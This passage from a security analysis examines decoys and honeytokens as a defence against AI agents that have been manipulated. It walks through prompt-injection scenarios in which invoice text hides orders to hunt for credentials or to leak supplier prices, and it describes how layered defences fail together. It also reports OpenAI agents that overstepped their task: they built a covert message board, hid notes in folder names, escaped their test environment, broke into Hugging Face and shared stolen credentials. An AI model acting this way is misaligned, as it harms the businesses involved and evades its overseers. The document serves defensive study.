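Here μ is the average of the known writing samples. Subtracting it removes what all the models have in common, and the cosine is close to 1 when the remaining patterns are alike. Writing alone was much less reliable than a name. In tests on tasks or harnesses missing from the training data, matching by writing alone identified the right model out of 15 in 36 to 54 per cent of runs. Using names and writing together gave 90 to 92 per cent.

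A separate decoy identifies the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. It holds a request open for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and it offers several fake credentials in formats that different harnesses partly hide from the model. It correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 per cent of runs.

Attackers can tell their agents to give a false model name. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to do this, the agents complied in 92 per cent of runs. The combined method's accuracy fell from 95 to 8 per cent, because it accepts any valid name. Writing alone still identified the model 77 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a name only if they had writing samples for that model, which raised accuracy to 79 per cent. But all three false names in the test belonged to models without samples. An attacker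 who chose a model with samples would presumably still get past the new rule.

Asking for information as part of the connection also worked far better than planting instructions for the agent to follow. In a comparison on five models, the connection request obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs. A standard prompt injection asking for the same information failed in all 30 runs. Every agent whose messages the researchers analysed recognised it as an injection, and many concluded that the server was a trap.

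Even when the method identifies the model correctly, it doesn't identify the attacker, because many unrelated attackers use the same model. A company can find out which model its own agents use without this method. The method might help with an unexplained decoy alert, since writing that matches none of the company's models would suggest an outsider, but the study didn't test this.

### Striking back

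Some decoys run code on the attacker's machine, as NebuSec's planted files did with ARTEX. This can reveal a lot about an attacker, but Pasquini and colleagues object that such methods aren't generally applicable because they can count as "hack-back", where the defender breaks into the attacker's computer in return. The attacker may also be using a machine taken over from an innocent third party. If a manipulated agent uses the decoy, the code would run on the company's own server.

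## What do decoys add to guardrails, output monitoring and access limits?

A company that runs the accounts assistant will have other protections besides decoys. It can filter what the assistant reads, check what it is about to do, limit what it can reach, and rely on the model to refuse bad instructions. These protections use different information, so they tend to miss different things.

| Layer | What it observes | When it acts | What it misses | What it costs |
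|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model guardrails (training and instructions) | Everything in the model's context | While the model chooses its next step | Hidden instructions that resemble part of the job | Little to run, but some refusals of proper work |
| Input filters | Documents and tool results on their way to the model | Before the model reads them | New wordings, less common languages, requests in ordinary business terms | A delay on every document, and harmless documents blocked |
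| Output monitoring | The model's replies and proposed tool calls | Before or after the action, depending on the set-up | Encoded data, and actions that look normal for the task | An extra check on each action, and reviewers' time |
| Access limits | The identity, destination and type of each request | When the agent makes the request | Harmful use of permitted access | Rules to write and maintain, and some jobs the agent can no longer do |
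| Decoys | Contact with things that no task needs | When the agent reads or uses the decoy | Any attack that stays on the agent's normal route | Little to plant, but upkeep and time spent on false alarms |

Guardrails, filters and most output monitors have to judge text, and they sometimes judge it wrongly. Anthropic reports that single attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which measures resistance to prompt injection. The rate rose to 5 or 6 per cent when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt between them. Someone who can e-mail invoices to a company can make 100 attempts at almost no expense. Adaptive attackers have also defeated published defences against prompt injection.

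Claude Code's auto mode uses a form of output monitoring in which a separate model checks commands before they run. Anthropic reports that it stops about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 harmless commands a day would have about four blocked by mistake. The 83 per cent figure is for agents that overstep on their own and may not hold for manipulated ones.

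Auto mode replaced human approval, which had worked poorly. Claude Code used to ask the user for permission at each step, and users approved roughly 93 per cent of requests, paying less attention the more they saw. Access limits eased this problem. Once Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox where it could work without asking, permission requests fell by 84 per cent. Limits take work to set up and reduce flexibility, but they can save work elsewhere.

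### When the agent looks for more credentials

Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to search storage for passwords and access keys and log in with any it finds. The assistant may read the "IT handover" folder, where the company has planted the decoy AWS key.

The input filter checks the invoice before the model reads it. It has a fairly good chance of catching an instruction to look for passwords, because such an instruction doesn't belong in an invoice. If the filter misses it, the model may still refuse to follow it. If the model obeys, its next step is a tool call that searches all folders for "access key". An output monitor could stop that call if its input includes the agent's task, which is to book an invoice.

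The next control, access limits, would stop the attack without a decoy if the assistant could open only its filing folder, because its search would find nothing. In this example the assistant can also open "IT handover", so it reads the decoy file and tries the key. The gateway recognises the key, refuses the request and raises an alarm.

By this point the filter, the model and the monitor have all failed without leaving any sign of it. The decoy alerts the company that something is wrong even though nobody recognised the attack text.

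However, the alarm comes late, and only because the assistant had enough access to search. In Ghifiardi's experiment, removing the real key prevented the thefts with or without a decoy. A decoy is most useful where the company can't cut the agent's access any further, or doesn't know that it should.

A lack of decoy alarms is also hard to interpret. If the filter and the model stop every attack of this kind, the alarm log looks the same as if nobody had attacked. To tell the difference, the company would need records of what the other layers blocked.

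### When the agent misuses access it already has

Now suppose the attacker has taken over the e-mail account of a genuine supplier. The attacker hides text in that supplier's next invoice, claiming that a new reconciliation procedure requires the payment confirmation to list the prices agreed with three named competitors. The assistant looks up the three companies in the supplier database, adds their prices to the confirmation and sends it.

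The filter receives a polite request for business information that doesn't mention passwords or secrecy. The model may recognize that one supplier shouldn't see another's prices, but it may also accept the explanation. Of the remaining layers, the output monitor probably has the best chance of stopping the message, provided someone has configured it to treat these prices as confidential. A monitor that looks only for passwords and card numbers would let the message through.

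The access limits in the example don't help, since the assistant is allowed to look up any supplier and write to any known one. The decoys don't help either, because the assistant never opens "IT handover", calls secrets_vault_read or tries a key it wasn't given.

Decoys' main gap is attacks that use only the access paths the assistant uses every day, so adding more decoys or making them more convincing doesn't help. Microsoft's invoice attack works this way. The log of such a leak shows only authorised calls, so Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and still misses some attacks.

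An agent can also misuse its access when no attacker is involved. OpenAI describes a case from May 2026 in its technical report on a later and more serious incident. Its agents were working on training tasks in closed environments, and some tasks depended on files the agents couldn't reach. One agent left a note in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

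OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential so that they could fetch packages. They built the board with that same credential and without exploiting any flaw. A decoy key elsewhere in the environment would have stayed silent throughout, because writing files to Artifactory required nothing that the agents didn't already have. A rule that let them download packages but not upload anything would have prevented the notes in this form. (The agents later found other ways to leave messages, including in the names of folders.)

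The equivalent for the accounts assistant would be a gateway that lets it look up only the supplier on the invoice it is processing. The request for competitors' prices would then fail, and the refusal would appear in the log. This takes more work than granting a general permission, since someone has to link each task to the right record and make exceptions for jobs that compare suppliers. Read-only access is simpler, and Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change it. However, read-only access would not prevent the theft of prices, because the assistant only needs to read them.

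A decoy inside the ordinary data covers part of the gap. The company could add a fictitious supplier to the database, much as Spitzner's hospital added a fictitious patient. An assistant that copies the whole supplier list would read the fake record and trigger an alarm. Looking up three named suppliers would not trigger it, but a harmless monthly report on all suppliers would.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

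A second layer helps only with the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose a guardrail misses 20 per cent of attacks and an output monitor misses 40 per cent. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 get past the guardrail. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses 40 per cent of those 200, so 80 attacks get past both, or 8 per cent of the total. But if the monitor misses every attack that the guardrail misses, all 200 get through and the combined miss rate stays at 20 per cent.

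In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

The last term is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first. A product's overall detection rate doesn't measure this, because it includes many attacks that the first layer would have stopped.

Decoys and guardrails can easily miss the same attacks. In an invented example of 1,000 attacks, the attacker tells the agent to search for credentials in half of them and to misuse access it already has in the other half. The guardrail is much better at stopping the credential searches, which look more suspicious. The decoy catches 80 per cent of the credential searches that reach it and none of the other attacks.

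| Type of attack | Attacks | Get past the guardrail | Caught by the decoy | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for credentials | 500 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Misuse of existing access | 500 | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The guardrail again misses 20 per cent of attacks overall. If the agent obeyed all 1,000 attacks, the decoy would catch 400 and miss 60 per cent. If the two layers failed independently, they would together miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. In the example they miss 18 per cent, because both do badly on requests that resemble ordinary work. An attacker who knows this can stop asking for credentials.

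The split is hypothetical, but Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee suggests that a routine-looking request can get past several layers at once. Anthropic's guardrails and classifiers both use what the user wants as their reference point. When the user has pasted in the harmful instructions, both can miss them for the same reason, so running both is little better than running one.

A decoy in the AWS credentials file might have done better in that exercise, since its alarm doesn't depend on who gave the instruction. But the alarm would have had to go off when Claude read the file, because the prompt told Claude only to send the credentials away.

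Layers can also fail together for technical reasons. If the same gateway enforces the access limits and reports attempts to use the decoys, an intruder who takes control of it can switch off both. The company could add a second alarm by having AWS report attempts to use the decoy key to a separate account that the gateway can't alter. OpenAI lists the independence of security controls among the lessons of its incident.

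### Official support for decoys

In 2026, several organisations recommended decoys more strongly than before, mostly for catching intruders. On 16 September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first detailed guide to decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. CISA assumes that intruders will eventually get in, and considers decoys especially useful against those who use valid credentials and the victim's own software, because ordinary monitoring struggles to tell them from staff.

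In its voluntary guide, CISA presents decoys as an addition to zero trust, an approach in which systems check each request even when it comes from inside the network. CISA rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high, and suggests that organisations check whether the security products they already own can produce decoys.

CISA's reasoning applies only partly to a manipulated agent. Like the intruders CISA has in mind, the agent holds valid credentials and makes requests that look normal. But those intruders usually have to explore a network before they find anything valuable, which gives them many chances to touch a decoy. The accounts assistant has less need to explore because it can reach supplier prices and bank details from the start.

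The guide's planning method may be more useful for agents than its argument about intruders. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* describes a worked example in which a medium-sized water company lists its systems, compares attackers' known techniques with what it can already detect, and finds gaps, including the theft of cloud backups. The company decides where decoys would help only after it has found these gaps. The same exercise for the accounts assistant would identify the theft of supplier prices as a gap, and show that the assistant's permission there needs to be narrower.

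The Infosecurity Magazine article also includes a little evidence about attackers' agents. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said her team had planted a file in a vulnerable container, containing an instruction for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven intruder the team tracked did so. A human intruder opened the file twice, recognised the bait and left it alone. The article doesn't give the number of intruders, and Morin cautioned that distracting an attacker doesn't contain it.

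*The “AI Vulnerability Storm”*, an earlier briefing on attackers' use of AI, advises organisations to build a capacity for deception, including honeytokens. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote it with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and other groups. According to SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 people contributed and more than 250 heads of security reviewed the text, all in a single weekend in April. The briefing reflects wide agreement among practitioners, but they reached it too quickly to have done any testing.

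OpenAI's recommendation is the most striking because its own agents had just carried out an attack. In July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity tests escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media (2026) reports that OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton described the incident in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Dalton's warning that attackers will soon deploy groups of agents like this on purpose.

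Wallace and Dalton recommended honeytokens mainly as a way to slow such agents down. In the talk, as quoted in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026), the argument was that an agent that finds a credential has to consider whether it will work or set off an alarm, and "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". This agrees with Tracebit's finding that a warning about deception can reduce how much an attacking agent achieves. Human experts reacted similarly in a test where they had read a decoy system's manual beforehand. They avoided detection, but only by going back to slower and older methods.

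The argument depends on the attacker expecting decoys. An accounts assistant that follows hidden text in an invoice probably hasn't been warned about them, so uncertainty won't slow it down. The speakers also didn't offer decoys as a substitute for access limits. Summify's automated summary of the talk lists dividing up the network and granting only necessary permissions as still essential.

### Would decoys have caught the Hugging Face intrusion?

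The agents in the July incident were OpenAI's own and went beyond their task without an attacker, but to Hugging Face they were intruders. Cox argues that Tracebit's products could have exposed them in both companies' systems. He names a decoy for each of eleven stages of the attack, six in OpenAI's systems and five in Hugging Face's.

At one stage, for example, the agents used a flaw in how Hugging Face read data files to extract secrets from a container. Tracebit would have put a different decoy credential in every container, so an attempt to use one would have shown which container had leaked. The agents later became able to run commands in another container, and the decoy there would have revealed this too. Cox considers such precise alerts valuable when many agents are active at once. Hugging Face reported that it had to piece together thousands of faint signals, with the successful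 route hidden among thousands of failed ones.

Cox's analysis is a vendor's retrospective, and nobody has tested it. He chose decoys already knowing the attack's route, which a security team wouldn't know in advance. Many of his alarms would also go off only if the agents tried a decoy credential after finding it. He concedes that, as the vendor, he is naturally inclined to think agents would find it hard to avoid every decoy.

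OpenAI's account gives him some support. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on a message board for other agents to use. Agents that check and share credentials this way would quite likely have tried a decoy too.

However, Cox's list begins when the agents broke into Artifactory, so it leaves out the message board they had built earlier with the access OpenAI gave them. OpenAI also had other warnings, including a monitoring tool's report on 27 June that agents were scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents overloaded Artifactory a week later.

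Cox argues that a decoy alarm is clear enough for a company to act on without waiting for a person, which could have helped that day. But the responders already knew that the agents were behaving in unplanned ways, and staff could have dismissed a decoy alarm because agents in such a test are supposed to break into things.

### Decoys and more urgent work

The strongest practical objection to decoys is that security teams have more urgent things to do. Even the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing, which recommends decoys, lists deception ninth among its eleven actions. It rates six actions as critical and recommends starting most of them, such as patching and AI governance, within a week. Taking inventory of systems and removing weaknesses should start within a month. Deception can wait up to 90 days, and other work may well have become more urgent by then.

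External requirements don't make decoys a higher priority. NIST, the US standards agency, included them in May 2026 among its enhanced requirements for protecting sensitive government information, but it doesn't expect agencies to adopt every requirement in the set, and CISA's guide is also voluntary.

It is also hard for a team to show that decoys are worth the effort. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre surveyed organisations during trials of decoys in 2025. Most believed that decoys could be valuable, but measurements of the results were hard to find. Ninety per cent of participants would not publicly announce that they used decoys, so other companies rarely hear about successes. If a decoy triggers no alerts for a year, a manager has little reason to put more work into it.

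For AI agents, this objection is right about the order of work. The first step is to remove real keys from the accounts assistant's reach. The next is probably to restrict which suppliers it can look up, because that also protects against attacks that no decoy would catch. A team that plants decoys before doing either may get an early alarm, but the assistant can still do the same damage.

The objection is weaker when the team can add decoys to work it is already doing, such as removing real keys or setting up a gateway and deciding which tools the assistant may call. Larger projects, such as a full decoy network with its own staff, are harder to justify for a company that hasn't yet listed what its agents can reach.
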